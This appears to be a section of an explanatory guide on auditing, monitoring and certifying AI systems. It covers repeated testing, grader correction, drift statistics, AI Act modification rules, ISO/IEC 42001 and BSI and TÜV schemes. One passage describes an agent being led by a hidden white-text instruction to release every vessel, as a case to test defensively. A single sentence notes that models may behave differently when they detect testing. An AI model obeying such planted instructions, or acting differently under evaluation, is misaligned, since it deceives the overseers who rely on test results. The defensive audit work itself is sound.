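| Loss of privacy or security | It repeats a patient's name that it should mask | Attempts to extract confidential data |
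| Bias | Small clinics get less complete guidance than large ones | The same request on behalf of different groups |
| Instability under change | The model's supplier releases a new version | Repetition of all earlier tests |
| Attacks and misuse | A retrieved document contains hidden instructions | A collection of known attacks |

Because an AI system's answers to the same question can vary, testing each question once is not enough. If a forbidden request succeeds 2% of the time, a tester needs 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A user who tries 100 times has an 87% chance. Auditors should therefore report how many times they repeated each request as well as how many different requests they used.

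Nobody can read that many answers, so testers often have another language model grade them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the grader recognises 90% of harmful answers but also objects to 5% of harmless ones. It will flag 18 harmful and 49 harmless answers, and report a rate of 6.7% instead of 2%. If q is the reported rate, s the share of harmful answers that the grader recognises and f its rate of false alarms, the corrected rate is

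(q − f) / (s − f) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 2%

The correction depends on accurate estimates of s and f. If the tester believes that f is 4%, the result rises by half, to 3.1%. Experts therefore need to grade a random sample themselves, including answers that the grader accepted.

Formal verification has been applied to language only in limited ways. One task in the 2026 competition concerned small networks that decide, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the small network then classifies. The tools had to prove or refute that the network gives the right answer for every set of numbers within a range around a sentence and its paraphrases. The winning tool proved this in 418 of 1,080 cases and refuted it in the other 662. Neither result transfers directly to real conversations, because a new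 paraphrase may fall outside the range, and a set of numbers that the network misclassifies may not correspond to any sentence.

AI agents can take actions as well as produce text. Suppose the weld manufacturer has an agent that reads suppliers' documents, writes inspection reports and can release vessels for delivery. A supplier could hide an instruction to release every vessel in a document, using white text on a white background. The auditor should plant such documents in an isolated copy of the system and then check the delivery database, because the agent's report may not mention the release. Zhou recommends testing the filters, the model with its retrieved documents, and the surrounding application as separate layers, which helps locate the fault.

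Small error rates also add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting all the steps of a 50-step task right, if the errors are independent and it never corrects them. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks as well as single steps. Some models also detect signs that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, so good test results are weaker evidence of how they behave in use.

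### One fixed test or common rules of evidence

Certifiers have many partial methods to choose from and must decide what to require of everyone. *Actionable Meta-Requirements*, published in October 2026, proposes requirements for the audit itself. Its researchers screened 2,890 publications and derived 43 requirements from 74 of them. They then invited 1,720 practitioners to rate each requirement, received 143 replies and used 128. Comments from two participants led to a 44th requirement, on models, data and services supplied by other companies.

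| Group | Subjects | Example for the weld system |
|---|---|---|
| Human (16 requirements) | Standards and governance, engagement, definition of robustness, knowledge and skills | State that the audit covers dirt and exposure, but not hackers |
| Functional (23) | Checks of data, model and outputs; integration into workflows; human involvement; evaluation; monitoring; communication | Test with a dirty detector and report the limits of the result |
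| Quality (5) | Efficiency, adaptability, accessibility, configurability | Set the amount of dirt to match the plant |

In the survey, 81% of ratings expressed agreement. Support for individual requirements ranged only from 72% to 88%, so the ratings hardly show which ones matter most. The participants were also not typical auditors, since more than half were aged 18 to 24 and only a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. Nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the list find more faults. The list works best as a checklist for avoiding omissions, and the literature review supports it better than the survey does.

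The researchers advise certification bodies against prescribing a single test, metric or threshold, because robustness always refers to particular conditions. A test with fog suits a car's camera but is pointless for X-rays of welds, where a good result would mislead the buyer. The researchers want common rules on how to state a claim, what minimum evidence it needs, how to disclose limited access and when to repeat the assessment. Providers could choose their methods but would have to justify the choice.

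Buyers need fixed tests to compare products. If one manufacturer tests its weld system with light dirt and another with heavy dirt, customers cannot tell which system is better, even if both manufacturers follow the rules of evidence. Fixed tests also prevent a provider from choosing the disturbances that its system handles best. In the verification competition, all the tools faced the same tasks under the same conditions, so the organisers could rank them and expose errors that their developers had missed.

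The competition also shows how fixed tests become less informative over time. Nine tools solved every task in one set, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Another set's designers complain that many older tasks have become too easy or are still too hard to be informative. The organisers also want participants to tune their tools less to the competition. A permanent certification test would have the same problems.

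The two positions overlap, since *Actionable Meta-Requirements* also calls for standard metrics where they exist. For products that face the same disturbances, an industry body could set the disturbances and the metric, and select new test images for every audit. For example, all weld systems would be tested with the same three amounts of dirt, so customers could compare the results. Each plant would still set its own pass mark according to the harm it can tolerate. For chatbots and agents, common rules of evidence are the better basis for now, because these systems have such different uses and any published list of attacks soon becomes outdated.

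## Oversight after approval: changes, drift and renewed audits

Each test described so far examines one version of a system under particular conditions, and a certificate based on these tests covers only that version and those conditions. The weld manufacturer's certificate would cover version 2.3 of the network, used on carbon steel 8 to 20 mm thick, with images from two X-ray machines at fixed settings. Five kinds of change can take the system outside what the certificate covers.

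| Change | Example at the weld plant | What the old test no longer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The manufacturer trains version 2.4 on another year's images | The detection rate, because 2.4 is a different network |
| New data source | Images from a sister plant enter the training set | The detection rate, and the assessment of the labels' quality |
| Changed upstream model | The supplier of the general image model replaces it with a new version | All results that depend on that model |
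| New use | The network starts to clear seams in stainless steel | Any claim about those seams |
| Changed environment | A detector ages, or a new welding process produces finer cracks | The assumption that today's images resemble the test images |

An auditor who checks the fingerprint of the network file will notice that someone has installed version 2.4. The check will not reveal a new use or a changed environment, because neither alters the file. A change in the environment is the hardest to notice, since it can happen without anyone deciding on it.

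### Monitoring, step by step

The manufacturer first has to choose which signals to monitor. Image brightness, steel thickness and the X-ray machine used describe the network's inputs. Its scores and the share of images it flags describe its outputs. Inspectors' verdicts and failed pressure tests show whether those outputs were right. Most of this information is already in the event log.

Each signal needs a fixed reference, usually from the certification test or the first months of operation. If images get 1% darker every month and the manufacturer compares them only with the previous month's, it will see almost no change, even though the images will be 21% darker after two years.

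*Trustworthy AI Operations*, a Fraunhofer IAIS whitepaper (Fink, Helmer et al., 2026), suggests two standard tests for detecting a change without knowing the correct answers. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits numbers such as brightness, and the chi-square test suits categories such as the machine. Both show whether a difference is probably more than chance, but not whether it is large enough to matter. With two sets of a million images each, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the usual 5% level flags a change even if the share of images below some brightness level differs by only 0.2 percentage points.

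The population stability index measures the size of a change. The manufacturer sorts the values into bins and compares each bin's current share a with its reference share e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e)

Suppose each X-ray machine used to supply half of the images, and now one supplies 70% and the other 30%:

(0.7 − 0.5) · ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) · ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats index values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major change. The rule ignores sample size. With ten bins and the plant's 80 images a day, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.11, so the manufacturer should compare monthly data rather than daily data. The formula also requires a division by zero when a category is absent from the reference data, as images from a third machine would be, so a new category needs its own alarm.

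The manufacturer should decide in advance who responds to an alarm and how quickly. Bitkom's *Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2026) likewise recommends building monitoring and escalation into daily work. Fink and colleagues describe thresholds that can trigger sending a notification, adding data or retraining. Automatic retraining is risky for a certified system because it can replace the tested version with an untested one, so a person should look for the cause before any retraining. If the detector is dirty, staff should clean it and send that machine's images to an inspector until it is clean.

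Finally, the manufacturer records the alarm, its cause, the decision and who made it. It should also record dismissed alarms, because an auditor will want to know why staff dismissed them.

### Drift without loss, and loss without drift

A change in the inputs does not always reduce performance. Suppose the network misses 0.5% of cracks on machine A and 1.3% on machine B, and both machines see equally many cracks per image. If they share the work evenly, the network misses 0.9%, which is within the 1% limit. If A's share rises to 70%, the miss rate falls to 0.74%. If B's share rises to 70% instead, the miss rate rises to 1.06%, which is above the limit. The index is 0.17 in both cases, so an alarm is a reason to measure performance, not proof that it has dropped.

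Performance can also drop while the inputs look stable. Only 1% of the images show cracks, so even a complete change in the cracks' appearance would hardly affect a statistic calculated over all images. The correct answers can also change, which is called concept drift. If a customer lowers the rejection threshold for cracks from 2 mm to 1 mm, the same image may need a different answer. No test of the inputs alone can detect concept drift.

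### When correct answers arrive late

The miss rate matters most, but the plant learns of a missed crack only through a pressure test, a re-examination or a burst vessel. The manufacturer plans to have a person re-examine 200 cleared images a month, but this sample is too small to reveal a rise in the miss rate quickly. The network clears about 18,800 sections a year, and at the permitted miss rate, two of them contain a crack. A sample of 2,400 images a year would include a missed crack about once every four years. Even if the miss rate rose to 10%, the first missed crack would take almost five months on average to appear in the sample.

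The manufacturer would learn more by sending test pieces with known cracks through the line among the ordinary seams. With ten test pieces a week, a miss rate of 10% would produce about one miss a week, compared with about five a year at the permitted rate. Test pieces quickly reveal a dirty detector or a wrong setting, but they cannot show that real cracks have begun to look different, so the manufacturer still needs re-examinations. It could also re-examine images that the network only narrowly cleared, but should count them separately from the random sample.

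When late answers arrive, the manufacturer should use the seam number to assign each one to the month the network made its decision. Recent months will look better than they are, because some of their failures have not been discovered yet. To compare months fairly, the manufacturer can count only the failures discovered within, say, a year of each decision.

### "Trustworthy AI Operations" at BITMARCK

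Monitoring depends on people who have the time and authority to act on it. Fink and colleagues therefore extend MLOps, a common way of organising the development, release and monitoring of machine-learning systems. Their version, TAIOps, works on three levels. The company sets principles, responsibilities and acceptable risks. The development process has "quality gates", fixed points where a team must address risk and quality. For each system, the team then chooses metrics for testing and monitoring. They warn that setting ethical goals without implementing them can amount to greenwashing, and that using technical methods without a goal wastes resources.

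The whitepaper's case study is BITMARCK, an IT company whose customers include more than 80% of Germany's statutory health insurers. Its projects go through six phases, from the first idea to pilot and production. At the start of each phase, the team fills in "decision records" of what it decided, who took part and what the arguments were. The team must satisfy a checklist before entering the next phase. In the whitepaper's fictional example, an early record on possible discrimination leads to three others, on the training data, the training process and the monitoring of outputs.

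BITMARCK introduced the method in one team and then extended it to others. Data scientist Lisa Prepens called the first round an enormous amount of work and could not always see what the questions had to do with the project. The second round was easier because most of it built on earlier answers. Sermad Abbas, who wrote the chapter, warns that if teams postpone the records, they may use them only to justify decisions they have already made, since changing course would delay the project. An auditor should therefore compare the dates of the records with those of the code.

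The BITMARCK case only partly supports the whitepaper's conclusion that TAIOps has already established itself as an effective framework. It describes staff experience with documentation during development, but gives no figures on effort or faults found, and no example of drift that monitoring caught. BITMARCK's teams can repeat development steps within a phase but do not return to an earlier phase, so a system that changes in production would need a checklist for each new version.

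### What the AI Act requires after market entry

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. Under the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 72*, providers must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse performance data to evaluate whether a system still complies. Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The companies that use the system hold much of the data, so a provider should secure access to it in the sales contract.

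The Act originally called for a binding template for the monitoring plan. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers in sensitive areas such as recruitment will then have three months before the main requirements apply.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authority, the provider must not change the system in a way that could obscure the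 cause. A crack found by the pressure test would not count as a serious incident, but the manufacturer should investigate it just as carefully, because the network missed it.

Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the monitoring and reporting duties for AI in regulated products as applicable since 2 August 2026. But the requirements that providers would have to monitor, and the rules on which of these systems are high-risk, apply only from August 2028, so it is unclear what providers have to do until then.

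If the first unit of a model is on the market before the main requirements apply, the provider can keep selling units under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This exemption spares companies from redoing finished products, but it also gives them a reason not to improve those products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

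### Which changes require a new assessment

The Act calls a change a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider. The Act exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

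The weld system may fall outside these rules because it is a factory tool, but its role in quality control alone would not exempt it. The 2026 amendment excludes only systems used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, and systems whose failure would endanger people still count as safety components. For the following three changes, suppose the system is high-risk.

**Planned retraining.** The initial assessment allows the manufacturer to retrain the network every two years on images from the same two machines, and to install the new version only if it passes a fresh test as strict as the first. Retraining within these limits is not a substantial modification. A manufacturer that installs a version that failed the test breaches the plan. An auditor should reject a plan to retrain every three months, because each test would need at least 299 new cracked sections and the plant produces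 only about 50 a quarter.

**Adding a third X-ray machine** to the instructions would probably be a substantial modification, since the initial assessment did not mention one and nobody knows how well the network performs on its images. The manufacturer might argue that the AI system has not changed because the network stays the same, but the intended purpose includes the conditions of use in the instructions, and these name only two machines. The manufacturer could have avoided a substantial modification by including a procedure for testing and approving new machines in the initial assessment.

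**Rating the welders.** The manufacturer begins to rank its welders by how many of their seams the network flags. This changes the system's purpose, although the network and the images stay the same. Evaluating workers' performance is a high-risk use under Annex III, so the change would be a substantial modification and would make the system high-risk if it was not already. The manufacturer would also have to revise its risk analysis, in which it rated fairness as unimportant because no decision concerned a person. If the network raises more false alarms on thick steel, welders who work on it will look worse than their colleagues.

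Other cases are harder to decide. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) considers a vendor that replaces the language model inside a recruitment tool and a company that extends the tool from entry-level jobs to all jobs. He wants the Commission's planned guidelines to list changes that count and changes that do not. He also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad plan lets them avoid later assessments, so auditors should insist that it specify the permitted data, the tests and the pass marks.

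Schnurr argues that routine updates should generally remain exempt, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and such companies would benefit from a narrow definition, though the paper states that the views are the author's own. Schnurr acknowledges the main risk, that many small updates can add up to a large one. If six updates each lowered a detection rate by 0.1 percentage points, it would fall from 99.5% to 98.9%, and a test could easily miss each drop. He suggests periodically reassessing the accumulated changes. Providers can also compare every version with the one originally assessed, not just with its predecessor.

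A change to one system can also affect another. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate, but its scores mean something slightly different. The second system may perform worse, although nobody has changed it and neither system has undergone a substantial modification. Providers should therefore find out which other systems use their outputs and test them together before an update.

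A new assessment can sometimes reuse parts of the previous one. Schnurr cites the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which providers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. For the third X-ray machine, the manufacturer would need new crack tests but could probably keep most of its data protection file.

### Surveillance audits or continuous auditing

Certifiers commonly check on certified organisations in periodic surveillance audits, often once a year. In continuous auditing, software checks records or system behaviour all the time and reports deviations to an auditor. The idea comes from accounting, where Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described such a system for billing at AT&T in 1991. There seems to be little direct evidence on which approach finds more faults in AI systems. Lupo, Vo and Locke argue that one-off audits cannot keep pace with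 AI agents, which is a reason to check more often but does not show that continuous checks work.

The benefit of finding faults sooner is easier to estimate. If a fault begins at a random time between two annual audits and nothing else reveals it, it goes undetected for six months on average. The weld plant handles 10,000 sections in that time. If the fault raised the miss rate to 10%, about two cracked sections would leave the plant over those six months, compared with 0.2 at the permitted rate. Ten test pieces a week would probably expose the fault within a few weeks.

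Surveillance audits mainly take auditors' time and preparation by the company. Continuous auditing also requires data connections, storage and time to deal with alarms. If the plant tests 20 stable signals every working day at the 5% level, it can expect 250 false alarms a year. At half an hour each, they would take up about 16 working days. Stricter thresholds reduce this work but delay the discovery of real faults.

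The two approaches also detect different problems. Software can compare brightness with a reference every day, but it won't detect that a supervisor has begun using the system to rank welders unless someone has set it up to check for that. An auditor on site can ask what people use the system for. It therefore makes sense to monitor known risks continuously, visit periodically to look for unexpected ones, and carry out an extra audit after a serious incident or a substantial modification.

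Someone also has to check the monitor, because the provider usually runs it, sets the thresholds and can switch off alarms that its staff find annoying. An auditor can plant faults in an isolated copy of the system, for example by darkening the images or installing an old version of the network, and measure how long the alarm takes to go off. The auditor should also review every threshold change since the last visit and investigate a random sample of dismissed alarms. If the auditor's own firm built the monitor, a different firm should do these checks.

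## Management-system certificates and auditors' reports

A large company may have to routinely monitor dozens of AI systems, retrain them and handle their alarms. An auditor can examine how the company organises this work instead of testing every system. The company then gets either a certificate for its management system or an attestation report with the auditor's opinion on its controls.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

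ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and processes by which an organisation controls its work with AI. It has the same structure as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must set objectives, assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society, and decide how to treat the risks. It must also train staff, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

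An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, the system lifecycle and suppliers. The organisation chooses the ones it needs and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it included or left out each control.

The weld manufacturer might set the objective that every version of its network flags at least 99% of cracked sections. It would name the engineer who may release a new version, keep records for each dataset, and have an employee from another department check once a year that staff follow the rules. The manufacturer would choose the 99% figure itself, because ISO/IEC 42001 contains no detection rates or other performance thresholds.

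### From application to renewal

Certifiers follow the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the additional rules for AI in ISO/IEC 42006. India's accreditation board, NABCB, assesses certifiers using a checklist that reproduces many clauses of both standards, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

The manufacturer and the certifier start with the scope. The manufacturer could seek a certificate for weld inspection alone and leave out the chatbot in its sales department. If an outside data centre runs the weld network, the risk assessment has to address that dependence. The manufacturer must also tell the certifier in advance which confidential material, such as source code or raw data, it will withhold. If the certifier decides it cannot audit adequately without this material, the audit must wait until the two agree on access.

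In stage 1, the auditors study the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2, in which they check whether staff do what the documents describe. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, stage 2 includes interviews and observation and typically takes one to three weeks. At the weld plant, the auditors might pick version 2.2 of the network and ask for its training record, test report and release approval. If they found that the plant had installed that version nine days before anyone signed the test report, this single lapse would probably count as a minor nonconformity. Having no release check at all would be a major one. The manufacturer has to correct major nonconformities before it can receive the certificate. For minor ones, it needs a correction plan that the certifier accepts.

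The certificate is valid for three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, the first within 12 months of its certification decision, and a recertification audit before the certificate expires. The manufacturer must promptly tell the certifier about major changes to its management system. Retraining the network would not normally be such a change. A product certificate for version 2.3 would not cover version 2.4, but the management-system certificate would remain valid as long as the manufacturer released 2.4 under its usual process.

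### What a buyer can infer about the model

Suppose two plants hold the certificate. Plant A set a target of 99%, and its network flags 99.2% of cracked sections. Plant B set a target of 90%, and its network flags 91%. Both have written policies, assessed their risks and met their objectives, but plant B's network misses cracked sections about 11 times as often.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the company has achieved the objectives of its management system, so they would ask for plant B's test report and could question how the plant arrived at 90%. But they would compare the result with plant B's own target, and they would rely on the report rather than cut open welds to check it. A buyer who wants to know how well the network performs therefore needs the target and the test report as well as the certificate.

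The buyer should also check the scope, since a certificate that covers only the sales chatbot is irrelevant to welds. Every certificate has to name the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so the buyer can ask for that document.

The rules are meant to prevent companies from presenting the certificate as a product label. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The manufacturer may not put the certifier's mark on a vessel or its packaging. It may state on the packaging that its management system is certified, if the statement names the standard and the certifier and does not imply that the vessel itself is certified.

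ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that a certification audit of a management system "is not a legal compliance audit". The AI Act's quality management requirement has its own European standard, EN 18286, which came out in summer 2026 according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of certifiers

Auditors need specialised knowledge to judge whether an organisation manages AI responsibly (ISO, 2025). ISO/IEC 42006 therefore requires each auditor to have at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, at least one year's experience with AI systems, and 24 hours of training in auditing. Within the past five years, the auditor must also have spent ten days auditing management systems or taken part in three such audits.

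One year of experience with AI is not much for an auditor who has to recognise that a test set overlaps with the training data. The rules compensate for this partly by requiring the team as a whole to understand data science and machine learning. The team must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed. If a vessel burst, for example, the team would have to work out whether the test procedure, the release rule or the monitoring was at fault.

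Certifiers may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They may not carry out internal audits for these clients either, even under another name. During an audit they can point out a weakness but not recommend a specific solution. An annex governs how long an audit must take. The certifier can divide the time among its auditors but not reduce the total, which makes it harder to win clients by offering a shorter audit.

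Under the standard, the leader of an audit team should have gained experience under someone who has carried out at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because the field is new, few people have done that many, so audits under the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 can count instead during a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication.

ISO/IEC 42006, which Germany's accreditation body DAkkS helped to draft, appeared in July 2025. It is being adopted as a European standard, and DIN (2026) published the draft in German and English on 24 July 2026 and took comments until 24 September. ISO/IEC 42001 is also being adopted, and DIN Media's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) lists a European draft from November 2025. Certifiers in Europe can use the international versions in the meantime. Adoption alone would not make either a harmonised standard under the AI Act, because the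 Commission would also have to cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

### How many certificates exist

There seems to be no reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Certifiers' advertised totals are little help. For example, DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* lists 90,000 certificates, but that figure covers DNV's whole business.

Accreditation dates give a rough idea of how young the market is. DEKRA's *International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) announced in November 2025 that the US accreditation body ANAB had accredited the company for this standard. In the same month, ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported British and Dutch accreditation for the BSI Group, a British certifier unrelated to Germany's BSI. The German certifier DQS (2026) received ANAB accreditation in February 2026.

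A certifier can issue certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should check whether the certifier is accredited. Even an exact count of certificates would show only how many organisations had passed an audit, not how many AI systems they run or how well those systems work.

### How an attestation report comes about

ISAE 3000 is an international standard for auditors who examine something other than past financial statements, such as a sustainability report or the security of a cloud service. According to Bitkom, reports under C5, BSI's catalogue for cloud services, can be based on either ISAE 3000 or a German standard, IDW PS 860.

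Suppose the weld manufacturer offers its network to other plants as a cloud service. The plants upload X-ray images and get back "clear" or "inspect". The manufacturer's management describes the service and its controls, meaning the checks built into daily work. For example, a technician runs reference images with known cracks through the service every morning. Management also declares in writing that the description is accurate and that the controls meet a set of criteria, such as one of BSI's catalogues. The auditor then tests the controls and writes an opinion.

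Some auditors' reports cover only whether the controls are suitably designed (type 1 in C5). Others also cover whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months (type 2).

| | Type 1: design on a given date | Type 2: design and operation over a period |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would the morning check catch a faulty version if the technician carried it out? | Did technicians carry it out all year and respond to failures? |
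| Typical evidence | The written instruction, the reference images, one demonstration | The same, plus records from a sample of days |
| What can still go wrong | Staff ignore the instruction | Staff stop following it after the period ends |

The level of assurance is a separate choice. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as that the controls operated effectively. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only having found nothing to suggest otherwise.

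The amount of work an auditor does greatly affects the chance of finding a problem. Suppose the technicians skipped the morning check on 25 of 250 working days. An auditor who examines the records of 25 randomly chosen days has a 94% chance of finding at least one omission, compared with 41% for an auditor who examines five. ISAE 3000 does not prescribe these sample sizes. Customers should know which level of assurance they are paying for, although even reasonable assurance is not certainty.

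If the auditor finds a serious but contained problem, it gives a qualified opinion, which names an exception. If problems are widespread, it gives an adverse opinion, and if evidence is missing, it may decline to give an opinion. The manufacturer can still truthfully tell customers that it has an auditor's report, so customers have to read the opinion, the test results and any duties that the description leaves to them, such as keeping their X-ray detectors clean.

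In 2023, Germany's Institute of Public Auditors (IDW) adapted this procedure to AI in its standard IDW PS 861. The standard covers voluntary audits of AI systems outside the audit of annual accounts. Auditors can again examine the design alone or the operation as well. Because they examine a particular system, they get closer to the model than auditors do under ISO/IEC 42001. However, their opinion on the controls around a network cannot replace a measurement of how many cracks the network finds.

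### BSI's catalogues from C5 to A5

An opinion is only as demanding as its criteria. BSI has published several catalogues that auditors or the organisations themselves can use.

| Catalogue | Intended for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| C5 (first published in 2016) | Cloud services | Established basis for attestation reports |
| AIC4 (2021) | Cloud services that use machine learning | Available, but BSI is not updating it |
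| Criteria for finance (2025) | Banks, insurers and other financial institutions | Published |
| Criteria for generative AI (2025) | Federal administration | Published |
| A5, baseline module (2026) | Providers, developers and operators of AI systems | Draft, with comments closed on 31 August 2026 |

C5 covers ordinary IT security. AIC4 adds criteria for machine learning on robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* gives risk management as an example. C5 requires the provider to manage risks systematically, and AIC4 requires it to include attacks specific to AI. A customer therefore usually needs both reports.

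The AIC4 criteria leave much to the provider. For robustness, the provider has to analyse what could happen if the service is not robust, take safeguards, and tell customers how robust it is and what its limits are. BSI considers it an open question how far anyone can audit robustness or explainability. The catalogue covers bias only where it affects information security, so an auditor reporting on a recruitment service need not assess whether the service treats applicants fairly. The catalogue also does not cover whether the provider processes personal data lawfully.

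BSI warns that an AIC4 report does not necessarily mean that robustness, performance, data quality or bias are appropriate for the customer's use. In the weld example, the auditor could confirm that the manufacturer tests every version on carbon steel and discloses this limit. The report would be sound, but it would give a customer that welds stainless steel no evidence about its own seams. Customers have to compare the report with their own use and bear the remaining risk. BSI does not select the auditors or review their reports, and there is no procedure for certifying that a provider meets the AIC4 criteria.

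BSI has stopped updating AIC4 because international work on test criteria and methods is still moving quickly. The catalogue focuses on methods such as deep neural networks and random forests and would need additions for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

The 2025 catalogues address particular sectors. usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025) mentions fraud prevention, identity verification and risk assessment among the sensitive uses that make such criteria necessary. The same system can need different evidence in different sectors. A bank that blocks suspicious payments needs to know how many honest customers it will block, while a ministry that uses a chatbot needs to know whether confidential files can leak.

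A5 (AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture) is broader. According to usd, it is intended for organisations along the whole AI value chain, including those that develop, operate or oversee AI systems, and BSI published the draft only in German. Its baseline module is meant for any technology and use, so it cannot set one detection rate that suits welds, loan decisions and chatbots. Such figures would have to come from more specific modules or from the provider's own risk analysis.

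By early December 2026, BSI did not appear to have published a final version of A5, but the consultancy usd already lists it among the frameworks it can use for its *AI Audit* assessments. Customers who receive an A5 assessment should ask which version the auditor used, since the final criteria may differ from the draft.

### Auditing processes or testing products

Fraunhofer IAIS (2021) examined a working draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and distinguished the product perspective on trustworthy AI from the organisational one. Certifiers have to decide how much effort to put into each.

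The best argument for process audits is that they scale. Suppose a company runs 40 AI systems and each needs a test as large as the weld network's. Testers would have to find 40 × 299 = 11,960 difficult cases, and find new ones whenever the company retrained its models. Auditors of the management system can instead examine the rules the company applies to all its systems and then look closely at, say, four of them.

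How well sampling works depends on how widespread a problem is. If eight of the 40 teams ignore the rules, a random sample of four systems has a 61% chance of including at least one of theirs. If a single team ignores them, the chance is only 10%. Process audits are therefore better at finding bad practices that are common across a company than at finding a single dangerous system.

Process audits also cover changes that a one-time product test misses. A flawless test of version 2.3 doesn't show whether anyone will test version 2.4, respond when the detector gets dirty, or notice that a supplier has replaced its model. A process audit can examine all of this before the change happens.

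Good procedures are a weaker safeguard in AI than in workplace safety, where companies have long known how to prevent falls and burns. A team can follow every procedure and still train a network that fails in heavy rain, as BSI's traffic-sign test showed.

Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, written from the auditors' perspective, argues that auditors need not wait for a harmonised standard because a structured, risk-based approach already allows effective audits. This is convincing for records and controls, where auditors have long experience. The approach helps them assess a model's behaviour only if someone also supplies a threshold and suitable test data.

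Both approaches are harder to apply to AI agents. A company may create agents too fast for anyone to test each one, and an annual review of documents would miss those that existed for only a few hours. Lupo and colleagues call this a "scalability crisis" in internal audit. Auditors would have to examine the automatic rules that determine what an agent may do, and test whether those rules block what it may not do.

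For longer-lived systems, auditors could combine the two approaches by choosing one system without notice at each visit and having the company repeat part of its release test on fresh data. The weld plant could not supply 299 new cracks every year, but it could afford 30 test pieces. A network whose detection rate on such pieces had fallen to 90% would miss at least one of them 96% of the time. A network that still found 99% would also miss at least one about a quarter of the time, so a single miss should lead to a larger test before the company loses its certificate.

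## Certificates and quality labels for individual AI systems

A customer who buys pressure vessels cares more about whether version 2.3 of the weld network finds cracks than about how the manufacturer runs its AI projects. Several organisations offer voluntary certificates or labels for a single system in a particular use. To judge such a mark, the customer needs to know which system and use it covers, which criteria and evidence the assessor relied on, and whether anyone tested the system. The customer also needs to know what result would have meant failure, when the mark expires and what its holder may claim.

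### The joint TÜV programme

The TÜV companies compete for customers but have agreed on common criteria for AI. On 26 November 2026, TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* announced that their first joint certification programme would begin regular operation in 2027. This is slightly later than planned, since TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* had announced in September that certificates would be available from the end of 2026.

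The TÜV AI.Lab, which the TÜV organisations set up in 2023, developed the procedures. Companies can choose between three separate certifications, and the evidence they must supply depends on the use and its risks (Hesse 2026, *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*). The last column of the table illustrates each module with the weld system.

| Module | What the auditors examine | Possible audit of the weld system |
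|---|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Basic quality and safety requirements, for systems outside the high-risk category | Only possible if the weld system is not high-risk |
| AI Risk Coverage | The risks of the specific use and the provider's measures against them, through documents and site visits | Auditors check the calculation behind the 99% target and watch what inspectors do with flagged seams |
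| AI Assurance | In addition, selected properties of the system, such as resistance to unexpected inputs | Testers run images from a dirty detector through the network |

The step from AI Risk Coverage to AI Assurance matters most to a buyer. With AI Risk Coverage, the buyer learns that the manufacturer has a sensible plan for dirty detectors, but only AI Assurance would show whether the network works reliably when they are dirty.

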